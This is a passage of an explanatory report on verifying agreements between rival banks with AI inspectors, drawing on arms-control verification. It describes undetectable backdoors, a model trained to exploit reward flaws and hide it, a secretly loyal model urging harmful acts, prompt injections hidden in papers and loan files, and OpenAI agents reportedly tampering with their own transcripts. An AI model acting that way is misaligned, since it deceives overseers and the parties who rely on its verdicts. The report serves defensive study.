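Even in a guarded building, other software on the same chip can sometimes work out secrets from side effects of the processor's activity, and the timing and volume of network traffic can also reveal information. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer. Anyone able to certify signing keys could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran, and outsiders have few ways to inspect how a company designs and makes its chips. Gloria Z thinks the need to trust the manufacturer is the biggest problem. Two banks might reasonably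 assume that a chip maker wouldn't risk its business to help one of them cheat on a lending agreement, but China would have less reason to assume this about an American chip maker in an agreement with the United States.

### Deletion and its costs

Harack and colleagues consider using human assessors for cases that software can't settle. Each assessor could send out only one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that people outside the building can see. Because nobody can wipe their memories, assessors who read the most sensitive material might have to live and work in isolation for years afterward. Harack and colleagues think this extreme version would be unworkable in most cases.

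The operator of an AI inspector would have to keep the model from training on Bank A's files and also delete the inspector's notes, temporary copies, error logs and backups. An inspector working through 100,000 loans would need notes, such as the map of hypotheses in Forethought's sketch, and those notes could reveal more than any single file.

Large models usually run on graphics processors, which make it harder to keep the records confidential. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the protected modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to guarantee that no data remained from one job to the next. An operator would have to isolate the machines and turn their power off and on, which is expensive.

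Forgetting also makes the inspector worse at its job. If Bank A said in March that a chat channel never existed and in June that someone had deleted it, an inspector without a memory wouldn't notice the contradiction. Bank A could store the inspector's encrypted notes and return them each quarter, but then one inspection would influence the next, and the inspector would judge Bank A partly on notes the bank couldn't read.

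The nightly commitments could help if Bank A disputes a verdict after the operator has deleted everything. If the contract requires Bank A to keep its own records, a new inspector could use the commitments to confirm that they are the same files, then read them again. It might still reach a different verdict, since a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question.

### How much a verdict can reveal

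A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a report can take N different forms, it carries at most

log₂ N

bits. Suppose the inspector answers 12 questions each quarter and gives each answer one of four grades. There are 4¹² possible reports, or about 16.8 million, so each carries at most 24 bits. The table compares this with other kinds of report.

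| Report | Most bits per quarter | Most bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict | 1 | 4 |
| Compliant, not compliant or unable to tell | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Twelve questions with four grades each | 24 | 96 |
| 500 words of free text | about 2,500 | about 10,000 |

The last row assumes that the inspector could choose among 32 equally plausible words at each point, which gives five bits per word. The true total depends on how freely the inspector may write, but it will be thousands of bits for any report of useful length.

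Suppose the margins Bank A charges on loans run from 0 to 10.23 per cent in steps of 0.01. There are then 1,024 possible margins, so specifying one takes 10 bits. A year of yes-or-no verdicts couldn't reveal even one customer's exact margin. A year of graded reports could reveal nine, and a year of free text about a thousand.

These figures are upper limits, reached only if someone uses the reports as a code. Honest verdicts usually reveal less. If Bank B already thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that Bank A will pass, a yes-or-no verdict gives it only about 0.29 bits on average. The upper limit still matters to Bank A because it holds even if the model is working for Bank B.

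### When one bit is too many

A limit on the number of bits doesn't protect Bank A if Bank B chooses the question. "Is Bank A preparing a bid for Bank C?" has a one-bit answer that could be worth more than a thousand customers' margins. Bank B could also use each answer to choose the next question. If it knows that Bank A's lowest margin is between 1.0 and 4.2 per cent, it can ask whether the margin is above 2.6, and keep halving the range. After four quarterly answers, it will know the figure to within 0.2 percentage points.

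Neither bank would sign a contract with those questions in it, but an innocent-looking question can have the same effect. Suppose the contract lets Bank B name a group of loans and ask whether a person decided all of them. Bank B names the loans to one large manufacturer. If the inspector answers "unable to tell" because there are no such loans, Bank B has learned that the manufacturer borrows elsewhere. A safer contract would fix the questions before the first inspection, apply them to all large loans, and require both banks to sign any change.

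Trask and colleagues suggest differential privacy as the main technical tool for output privacy. It adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether any one record was in the data. Formally, for two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one loan, every possible output y must satisfy

P(y | D) ≤ e^ε × P(y | D′)

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one loan can raise the probability of any verdict by a factor of at most about 1.11.

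This would protect individual borrowers well but Bank A rather poorly, because the bank's most valuable secrets, such as its standard margin for small manufacturers, show up in thousands of loans, and hiding the effect of one loan doesn't hide them. The noise can also change the verdict. Suppose the contract allows 1,000 delegated loans a year and Bank A has 990. With ε = 0.1, the usual method adds or subtracts about 10 loans on average, so Bank A would have roughly an 18 per cent chance of failing the inspection.

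Bank B can learn from more than the verdict. If the result could arrive in any of the 168 hours of a week, the hour of arrival can carry up to 7.4 bits, far more than the verdict. A long delay, for example, might mean that the inspector found something suspicious and read more files. If the banks split the cost of computing, the bill can also leak information, because a total of up to $1 million, stated to the cent, can carry more than 26 bits. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide data in the last digits of timestamps, and that detailed readings of a chip's power use can reveal what it is processing.

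Follow-up requests could reveal even more. If Bank A has 50 branches and Bank B can see which ones the inspector asks about, the requests can carry up to 50 bits and suggest where Bank A has problems. The banks could have the inspector send these requests only to Bank A, release every verdict at noon on an agreed date, and charge a fixed fee. That would close these leaks, but Bank A's staff would still see what the inspector suspected.

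### A verdict that Bank B can check

The less a verdict reveals, the less evidence Bank B has to check a result it doubts. Trask and colleagues write that privacy "exists in tension with verification." Bank A would prefer a one-word report, but that would omit the second half of the report in Forethought's sketch, which covers the inspector's access to the data.

Bank B can make some checks on the inspector without seeing any of Bank A's data. An attestation shows which software ran. Since both banks know the model and the prompt, Bank B can also run the inspector on its own loan files, where it can find out the right answers, and see what mistakes the inspector makes. But both banks can examine the software fully only if the model is public, and Shumailov and colleagues note that an attacker can practise misleading a public model in private.

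Other checks need a slightly longer report. Each quarter, the inspector could fill in a form with four entries:

- the verdict (three options)
- the share of sampled loans with complete records (four bands)
- the number of requests that Bank A refused (none, a few or many)
- whether it found signs of tampering (yes or no).

The form has 72 possible versions, so it carries at most 6.2 bits a quarter, or about 25 bits a year. That is roughly one-fourth of the limit for the 12 graded questions. Bank B would learn from the form whether a clean verdict came from a nearly complete set of records.

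The form wouldn't help Bank B catch mistakes of interpretation. If the inspector misread "Went with the model on this one", every entry on the form could still look excellent. A summary of the evidence would make the mistake easier to spot, but even a 100-word summary could carry about 500 bits under the same assumption as before. Bank A might prefer to let an arbitrator open 20 randomly chosen files a year and report only how many the inspector had misjudged. That report would carry at most 4.4 bits, but the arbitrator would have read 20 of Bank A's loan files.

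## Who would build, train and check the inspector?

Either bank could satisfy itself by building the inspector alone, but the other would then have no reason to accept it. Bank B needs to know that the inspector reports truly, and it would suspect one supplied by Bank A of overlooking delegated loans. If Bank B supplied the inspector, Bank A would suspect it of making false accusations or passing on prices, when Bank A needs to know that nothing leaks.

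Governments faced this conflict when they considered how to verify that a rival had dismantled its nuclear warheads. A foreign inspector with a good radiation detector could learn how the warhead works, and an owner who supplied the detector could rig it. Specialists call the checks that address these two risks certification and authentication. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, defines certification as how the host, who owns the warheads, gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use and won't reveal secrets beyond what the agreement allows. Authentication is how the monitor, who does the inspecting, gains confidence that the equipment is correct and complete. Both parties have to establish that the equipment does what the agreement specifies and nothing more.

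Both parties also want to be the last to handle the equipment, since whoever has it last could tamper with it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, suggest a way around this:

1. The parties design the equipment together.
2. The host checks several identical copies.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to examine in any way it likes.
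4. The parties lock the remaining copies away under joint seal and test the chosen one together.

Suppose the host has secretly altered five of ten copies. If the monitor takes one copy home, there is about a 28 per cent chance that it uses an altered copy and takes home a good one. If it takes three home, the chance that it uses an altered copy and takes home only good ones is at most about 13 per cent, however many copies the host alters. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, partly because someone has to keep track of every copy.

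The banks could use this method for the computers that run the inspector. They wouldn't need it for the AI model, because a fingerprint check would show whether the model is the agreed version.

### A box that answers pass or fail

In 2007 the UK and Norway began jointly building an information barrier, a system that measures something secret and displays only an agreed, unclassified result. Norwegian inspectors could not have free access to a warhead because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits the UK from helping it make them.

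Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered box connected to a gamma-ray detector. The box calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 from the characteristic pattern of gamma rays that plutonium gives off. The exact ratio in a warhead may be secret, so the box shows only whether it exceeds an agreed threshold. According to a UK government presentation (2012), the partners built two prototypes from a single agreed design in 2009, one in each country.

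The partners tested the box on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. They also wrote its software in both an ordinary programming language and code much closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. After eight years, the box could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom stress that it is a research tool and that using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

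In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, a Norwegian team played the inspectors. For security reasons, the British hosts wouldn't provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. The inspectors therefore couldn't tell how well their seals and detector would work, or whether the host could fake the measurement. Similarly, Bank B would need to know which mail and approval systems Bank A uses, even if it never sees what is in them.

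An AI inspector would be much harder to authenticate than the plutonium box. According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, an information barrier hides the secret data but lets the monitor know exactly how the equipment processes them. Knowing how a large neural network processes data would not be enough to predict its verdicts.

Brotz distinguishes two ways to check equipment. An exact comparison, such as the fingerprint check, shows that a program matches a trusted copy bit for bit. A functional comparison shows that a design does everything in the written requirements and nothing else. Nobody can make a functional comparison between a large language model and a requirement such as "decide whether a person made each loan decision". Even with simpler equipment, giving both sides the same level of assurance remained a challenge, according to Tolk and Benz (2018) in *An Architectural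 Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*.

### Four ways to supply an inspector

The banks could ask a neutral body to provide the inspector, train one together, adopt an open-weight model (one whose numerical settings anyone can download), or choose one inspector each.

| Design | Cost | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral body's model | High, because the body needs its own experts | The banks can't study the model, so it is hard to rehearse against | Both banks depend on the body and its staff |
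| Jointly trained model | Very high if the banks hide their training data from each other | Each bank's data can stay private | Each bank must rule out sabotage by the other |
| Open-weight model | Low | Bank A's files stay private, but anyone can study the inspector | Both banks depend on the original developer, but can examine its work |
| Two inspectors | About double the running cost | Bank B's chosen model reads Bank A's files, so strict containment is essential | Each bank mainly trusts its own choice |

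A neutral body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and says that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the two banks split the cost of five engineers at $1 million each, each bank would pay $2.5 million a year. Each is $10 million a year better off if both keep the agreement, so they could afford this, but many smaller pairs of rivals could not.

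Joint training would give both banks a say in the inspector, but either could corrupt it. Bank A could add hundreds of rubber-stamped loans labelled "human decision" to the training data, then show an auditor a corrected set. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues designed a system called Arc to catch this kind of switch (*Holding Secrets Accountable*, 2024). Arc issues a short cryptographic receipt that links a model to the data each party supplied, and extends the receipt whenever the model gives an answer. An audit can then confirm that it is using the original data and model without revealing them.

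The receipt would expose the switch but not the false labels, because Bank A would have committed to those from the start. Someone would still have to read a sample of the training examples to look for false labels. The banks would probably adapt an existing model together, since training a capable one from scratch would cost far more than their agreement is worth.

The most detailed plan for using several inspectors is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft on checking what rival states run in their AI data centres. The state under inspection, the state demanding the inspection and a third party would each have a computer in a sealed area of the data centre. All three computers would receive the same evidence, and no result would leave the area until they agreed. A disagreement would trigger an investigation. A computer rigged to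 leak data could send out one bit each time it caused a disagreement, so the parties would also need to limit how often this could happen.

This works best when there is one correct answer, such as the result of repeating a calculation. Two language models might give different verdicts on whether "Went with the model on this one" shows hidden delegation, even if neither has been rigged. If both inspectors had to agree on a verdict, Bank A's inspector could block every adverse finding. If the banks let a third inspector break ties, they would again depend on a neutral party, though only in disputed cases.

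Cankaya also describes a protocol close to what the banks want, called Agentic Witnessing. A language model reads private files and may return only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". The protocol relies on trusted execution environments, which Cankaya doesn't expect hostile states to accept. Cankaya lists how well such inspectors resist manipulation as an open research question.

### Practising against a public inspector

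Bank B can run an open-weight model on its own loan files, examine the model's internal activity and pay outside experts to look for flaws. The developer can't quietly change the model after the banks have approved it. If the model were available only through its developer's servers, Bank B could do little more than send it test questions.

But Bank A can download the same model and practise deceiving it. Suppose each rewrite of a set of incriminating records has a 2 per cent chance of deceiving the inspector. If the bank tests 200 independent rewrites in private, it has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Without a copy, it would get one attempt per inspection and risk exposure each time.

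Cankaya recognises this problem but points out that a cheater would still have to defeat every layer of the system at once. The parties could also re-examine old evidence with newer software. If Bank A has to keep its records for five years, with nightly commitments to prevent changes, it has to deceive future models as well as the one it practised on.

The banks could also approve five open-weight models and choose one at random after Bank A has committed to its records. Bank A could then be sure of a clean verdict only if its records would deceive all five. The random choice would help less if the same trick worked on all of them. Alternatively, a neutral body could give the inspector secret extra training, but then neither bank could examine the final version.

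### A backdoor that testing can't find

A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its output when someone supplies the right input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that tells them which digits of their application to change to get it approved.

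Write h for the tampered model, which answers +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Whoever holds the secret key can take any application x and make a slightly different one, x′, such that

h(x′) = −h(x)

One method can plant a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, which only someone with the right key can produce. The tampered model gives its normal answer unless the input has a valid signature hidden in its small details. Without the key, finding even one input on which the tampered and original models differ would take an infeasible amount of computing. For the inspector, the signature might be hidden in the last digits of timestamps across a batch of loan files. Bank B could test the inspector on a million of its own files and never trigger the backdoor.

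This method is provably undetectable only to someone who can just give the model inputs and see its outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the whole model and its training data. The dishonest trainer follows the correct procedure with the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any practical computer. The proofs cover two fairly simple kinds of model, and no one has shown that they extend to a large language model trained in the usual way.

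The banks could generate the random numbers together. If each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, the combination is random as long as one bank is honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it followed the agreed procedure, which takes considerably more computing than the training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works when the trainer provides only computing power. It is much harder when the banks also depend on the trainer's expertise, as they would with an AI developer.

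More recent work suggests that some backdoors are easier to defend against. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples, perhaps by labelling every file that contains a secret pattern "compliant". Kaneko proves that this attacker cannot install a backdoor whose pattern is too hard for the defender to learn. If training on, say, 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the pattern, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises it too.

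Kaneko tested four language models with two kinds of pattern that depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the pattern rose together, but when it was hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The result assumes that the defender already has enough examples of the pattern, which Bank B would not have before it caught Bank A using the pattern. It also helps only with working out what the pattern is, not with noticing that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover backdoors that come from the random numbers or are written directly into the model. The banks could rule out some of those by generating the random numbers together and letting each bank contribute only labelled examples. A dishonest bank could still plant a backdoor, but the other bank would have a realistic way to reconstruct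 it after an incident.

### What auditors found when they looked

Researchers have tested auditors by training models with secret aims and asking the auditors to find those aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring system that developers use to reward good answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

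Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a later study also found that questioning a model is a poor way to uncover a hidden aim. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions on the politician's behalf in certain narrow circumstances, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

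The researchers tried several audits that used only the models' outputs, including one in which another AI did the questioning. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured could hardly tell it from a normal model. Knowing the politician helped, but detection remained low overall. Checking the training data worked better. It identified planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though with more false alarms as that share fell. The secret loyalty survived when only one in 32 training examples was planted.

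The banks already know who would benefit from a disloyal inspector, which gives them one advantage. Bank B could focus on testing whether the inspector treats Bank A's files more leniently than identical files under another bank's name. But Bank A could have chosen a subtler trigger than its name, and the low detection rates suggest that Bank B shouldn't rely on such tests.

Training data seem to be more useful, but many developers of open-weight models publish only the weights and keep the data private. The banks could choose one of the few models with public training data, though it might be less capable, or ask the developer to let a neutral expert search the data on its premises.

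### When the supplier is also a suspect

Suppose the company that makes Bank A's loan-approval AI also supplies the inspector. If the inspector returned "not compliant", Bank A would have to use the company's product less. The company would therefore have a reason to make the inspector lenient. It could do this without a backdoor, by training the inspector to give bank officers the benefit of the doubt.

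This conflict is hardest to avoid when the parties are AI developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that people would decide which models to release, the AI systems best able to inspect their records would probably come from OpenAI, Anthropic or a direct competitor. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 had a similar problem, because the investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read records partly about its own conduct.

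Even an honest supplier might produce a biased inspector. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and people, and that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. They tested models that are now old, and only on summaries, so the effect may differ in size for loan files. But if Bank A's AI wrote the reasons for a decision and a closely related model inspected them, the inspector might well rate them too highly.

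If no capable model remained after the banks excluded every developer that does business with either of them, they could use inspectors from two competing developers, since a developer has little reason to protect its competitor's product. They could also test each inspector on files with known answers, half of them written with its own developer's AI, and compare its error rates on the two halves.

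Using two suppliers doesn't guarantee that the inspectors are independent, because both might be adapted from the same open-weight model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training, so both inspectors could inherit a backdoor from the original. For the same reason, Cankaya wants the three computers in the sealed area to come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible.

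Models with no common ancestor can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. So if two inspectors agree that an officer's vague remark shows careful review, Bank B should be only a little more confident than if it had used only one.

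### Rivals usually inspect each other

Arms control agreements offer some evidence on whether rivals want a neutral inspector. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, using a database of such agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent) in two-party agreements, but in only 53 per cent of those in agreements among more than two parties. The other multi-party mechanisms used a body created by the treaty or an existing outside organisation.

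The best-known example of mutual inspection is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of nuclear missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They argue that two parties can manage mutual inspections but hundreds can't easily coordinate them, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

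For two banks, this is weak evidence in favour of the design in which each chooses an inspector. The figures show what governments agreed to, not how well it worked, and the 61 mechanisms are not all independent choices, because one treaty can contain several. The inspectors at Votkinsk were also looking for missiles, which are hard to hide in a truck and easy to recognise, so they didn't need to read the factory's mail. Bank A might accept Bank B's chosen AI only because strict limits on its output would prevent it from telling Bank B what it had read.

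Neutral bodies had a larger role when one party suspected another of cheating. They ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms in the data but conducted nine of the 13 challenge inspections. The banks could divide the work similarly, with their own inspectors handling routine checks and a neutral body handling disputes.

They would still have to decide who can call in the neutral body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that countries have avoided demanding a challenge inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. They recommend automatic triggers for AI treaties, so that no country has to make the accusation. Bank B might be just as reluctant to accuse Bank A if the two also lend to each other, so the contract could require every disagreement between their inspectors to go to the neutral body automatically.

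## Could an organisation prepare its documents to mislead the inspector?

Bank A supplies the documents, no matter who supplies the inspector. It could write, alter, omit or add records until the inspector returns a clean verdict. This document preparation can take at least five forms.

| Form | What it might look like at Bank A | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving records out | The bank hands over its mail but not the chat channel where officers talk about clearing the queue | Replies to messages that aren't in the collection |
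| Burying records in volume | A few candid messages sit among millions of automatic notices and near-identical drafts | Far more material than the staff could have produced |
| Inventing human deliberation | Every approval comes with a paragraph of reasons that no officer thought of | Reasons that clash with login times or the borrower's accounts |
| Wording records to invite a misreading | Managers tell staff to write "confirmed after review" whatever they did | The same phrase on files with very different histories |
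| Placing instructions to the inspector | A loan file contains invisible text telling an AI reader to report that a person decided | Text in the file that doesn't appear on the page |

### What litigants already do

*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) identifies six weaknesses that could be used to sabotage the software lawyers use to search for documents in lawsuits. Some affect only software that learns from labelled examples, because a lawyer can choose examples that teach it to overlook damaging files. An inspector that works from a written definition avoids that problem, but it could still miss records that the organisation has withheld, buried or disguised.

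One of Guha and colleagues' main examples is a patent dispute between Qualcomm and Broadcom, in which emails from a mailing list weakened Qualcomm's claim. Broadcom used search terms and depositions, which are interviews under oath, to uncover Qualcomm's abuse of the process. Guha and colleagues imagine a single program searching for 100,000 patent documents and 21 emails about the mailing list. If it found every patent document and none of the emails, its overall recall would be 99.98 per cent. They therefore recommend measuring recall separately for each group of documents. At Bank A, the inspector could report one figure for loan files and another for chat messages.

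A cruder tactic is to bury the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. Families of the Sandy Hook shooting victims complained that the gun maker Remington had promised them thousands of relevant documents and then sent more than 18,000 random cartoons, along with 15,000 images of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising. In an antitrust case against US airlines, the plaintiffs received 3.5 million documents, of which only 16.7 per cent were relevant, although the test figures had suggested 58 per cent.

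The banks would have to pay for an AI inspector to read cartoons, even though they wouldn't bore it. A larger collection also contains more harmless messages that look suspicious. Software can easily remove exact copies, but slightly different versions are harder to catch. In Google's lawsuit with Oracle, eight automatically saved drafts of an important email got past Google's screening for privileged documents.

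### Instructions to the machine

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers they had posted online. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. The hidden text was white or microscopic, so a person would overlook it but software would read it. Ten of the papers contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

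The true number is probably higher, because authors could include the text for reviewers and delete it before making the paper public. Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin answers that a genuine trap wouldn't favour the author, and might instead tell the model to review a different paper.

The evidence on whether these instructions work is mixed. Lin cites research in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of the instructions from the real papers. The model mentioned negatives despite being told not to, and it would have rated the paper very highly even without the instruction.

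In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), attackers who repeatedly revised their instruction against a substitute reviewer raised scores more reliably than those who used fixed wording. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, reports that some models remain highly vulnerable to hidden instructions while others resist them much better. The banks would therefore have to test the exact model and prompt they planned to use.

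Lin recommends extracting a file's text, separately reading the text from an image of the page, and comparing the two. Anything that appears only in the extracted text is hidden. The comparison would also flag many innocent files at a bank with old paper contracts, because software often garbles words in poor scans.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest checking and cleaning everything that goes into the model. For example, if the approval log may contain only times and staff numbers, nobody can hide a sentence in it. Emails contain sentences, so the banks would need a filter that looks for instructions. Wang and colleagues describe one that caught many fixed instructions but did worse when attackers adapted to it.

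Hidden text would look very bad for Bank A, but the bank might not have written it. Lin notes that job applicants have put white text in their CVs to influence screening software, and a borrower could do the same in its accounts to influence Bank A's lending AI. The inspector would have to consider the instruction in the text. "Approve this loan" suggests the borrower wrote it, whereas "report that a person decided" suggests someone at the bank did.

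### Changing the impression without changing the facts

Some companies already teach their staff what not to write. Guha and colleagues cite a news report that Google trained employees to avoid terms that might interest antitrust regulators, such as "market" and "network effects". If Bank A told its officers never to write "the model decided", it would be hard to tell whether the bank was hiding delegation to AI or asking them to be precise.

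AI readers are sensitive to wording even when the facts stay the same. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), Wang and colleagues rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments without changing the methods, data or results. The rewrites succeeded in 75.1 per cent of cases and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Repeated reviews of an unchanged paper typically differed by less than 0.3 points. Papers tuned for one model also got higher scores from others.

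Even small edits to a document can mislead an AI reviewer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports a test on 100 papers in which researchers reworded only the abstract. AI ratings rose for more than 60 per cent of the papers, and for about 38 per cent the rise was too large to put down to chance.

These numbers don't show how often an inspector would fail, because an inspector has to establish what happened, while a review score measures quality. A clearer paper may deserve a higher score. More worrying for the banks, the reviewers sometimes softened or dropped their criticisms of limitations that hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers made 391 edits that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its claims. The AI reviewers' scores changed no more than after harmless edits.

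Suppose an officer's note says that the borrower's steady income covers the repayments, but the accounts show that the borrower lost money in three of the last four quarters. An inspector with the same weakness could accept the note because it reads like careful reasoning. The banks could reduce this risk by having one program list the facts that each note relies on and another check them against the accounts. The part of the inspector that reaches the verdict would then see the results of these checks but not the officer's prose.

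### A reason for every approval

Faking deliberation used to take a lot of work. If an officer needs 20 minutes to invent a convincing reason for a loan she never studied, inventing reasons for 100,000 loans would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 19 people. If an AI can do it for ten cents a loan, the total is $10,000. It can also imitate each officer's style and mention real details from each file.

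The inspector has to check whether a written justification fits the other traces that a real decision would leave, because a thoughtful paragraph isn't strong evidence that a person thought about the decision. A loan officer who spends three hours on an application logs in, opens the accounts, perhaps emails the borrower with a question, and has no meetings during that time. A forger would have to get all of these details right and make them consistent across the organisation's systems.

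AI can also help an organisation prepare misleading documents. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) describes a free program that generates the records of an imaginary company, built to test business software. Flynt explains that language models tend to contradict themselves about dates and facts when they write many related documents, so an ordinary program keeps a single log of events and the language models only turn its entries into prose. One imaginary technical fault can produce matching chat messages, support tickets, customer emails and an adjusted invoice. The program generates 15 kinds of record.

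In a test with ten such incidents, this method scored 0.46 higher than one in which models worked from one another's documents. The score measured how well the text matched the true facts. The weaker method had a different fault, which would help a forger. Once a model had invented a fact, the later documents repeated it.

The test measured agreement with the log, not the ability to fool an investigator. An imaginary company also has no real customers who might contradict it, whereas Bank A's borrowers keep their own emails. Other generators cover less. *WinSyn* (2026) produces only emails and lists meetings, chats and ticketing systems as gaps. *EmailBench* (2026) contains 65 written messages and 15 calendar events that were added later to match the meetings mentioned in them. At Bank A, a calendar that agrees with the mail would prove little if the bank could have generated both.

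Suppose the inspector makes 20 cross-checks on a forged file, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

But if one program wrote all the records from the same log, they would agree on every point, and the chance might be little better than the 10 per cent from a single check. Extra systems help only if Bank A can't easily coordinate what they contain.

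Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI-generated research in which auditors who also had the code, logs and records of each run were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for auditors who had only the paper. This is good evidence for looking beyond the written explanation, but the improvement depends on the logs being genuine.

### Checks on the records

The nightly commitments, which are fingerprints of each day's records, stop Bank A from rewriting old files. If they also cover a numbered list of the day's records, a gap in the numbers will reveal any that the bank later withholds. They would also help an honest bank by showing whether its own software had tampered with old logs, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts.

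Bank A could still have its AI write roughly 400 false reasons every working day, but it would have to do so before it knew which loans the inspector would choose. A bank that started writing them only when it received notice of an inspection would be too late.

The inspector can also choose its own sample and read the files directly from the loan system, instead of accepting a copy that Bank A has prepared. If 5 per cent of files are forged, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, but the inspector still has to recognise the forgery. Bank A's administrators run the loan system, however, and could show the inspector a different version of the files from the one the officers use.

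Payroll, calendar and login data can show whether officers had time to do what the files claim. If a proper decision takes three hours, an officer who worked 35 hours last week, with 15 hours of meetings on her calendar, had time for six. If she signed 11, she can't have spent three hours on each. Bank A could get around this check by employing 175 people as loan officers and having them sell insurance all day. Their pay and logins would look right, but the inspector could detect the scheme by checking who was selling the insurance.

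Records held by outsiders are better evidence because Bank A can't edit them. The tax authority has payroll filings, the landlord may have entry records, and borrowers have their side of the correspondence. If Bank A rents its AI, the supplier may have logs showing that the AI wrote the reasons for a loan a minute before the officer entered them. The contract would have to give the inspector access to these logs, and Bank A could avoid leaving them with a supplier by running an AI on its own computers.

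The banks could also plant documents whose contents they already know. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers hid markers in papers to make any AI reviewer include a particular citation. An average of 98.6 per cent of AI-written reviews included the citation. Organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning used hidden markers to catch reviewers who used AI after promising not to, and checked the results by hand before imposing sanctions.

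With Bank A's agreement, a neutral body could put similar markers in test loan applications. If a marker appeared in the reasons an officer had supposedly written personally, an AI would almost certainly have written them. The AI might not have made the decision, though, and the marker would mean little if the banks allowed officers to use AI for drafting. Rewording the text can also remove some markers.

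Test applications can reveal missing records as well. If the neutral body submitted 50 and Bank A withheld a random tenth of its files, there would be a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one test application was missing. A dishonest bank would withhold incriminating files, not a random tenth, so some test applications would have to resemble the incriminating ones.

When these checks give conflicting results, the inspector can answer "unable to tell" instead of guessing, but Bank A could then aim for that verdict by being slow and disorganised. The contract could require a human investigation after two such verdicts in a row, although this would sometimes punish an honest bank whose mail server had failed.

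### Recognising a counterfeit

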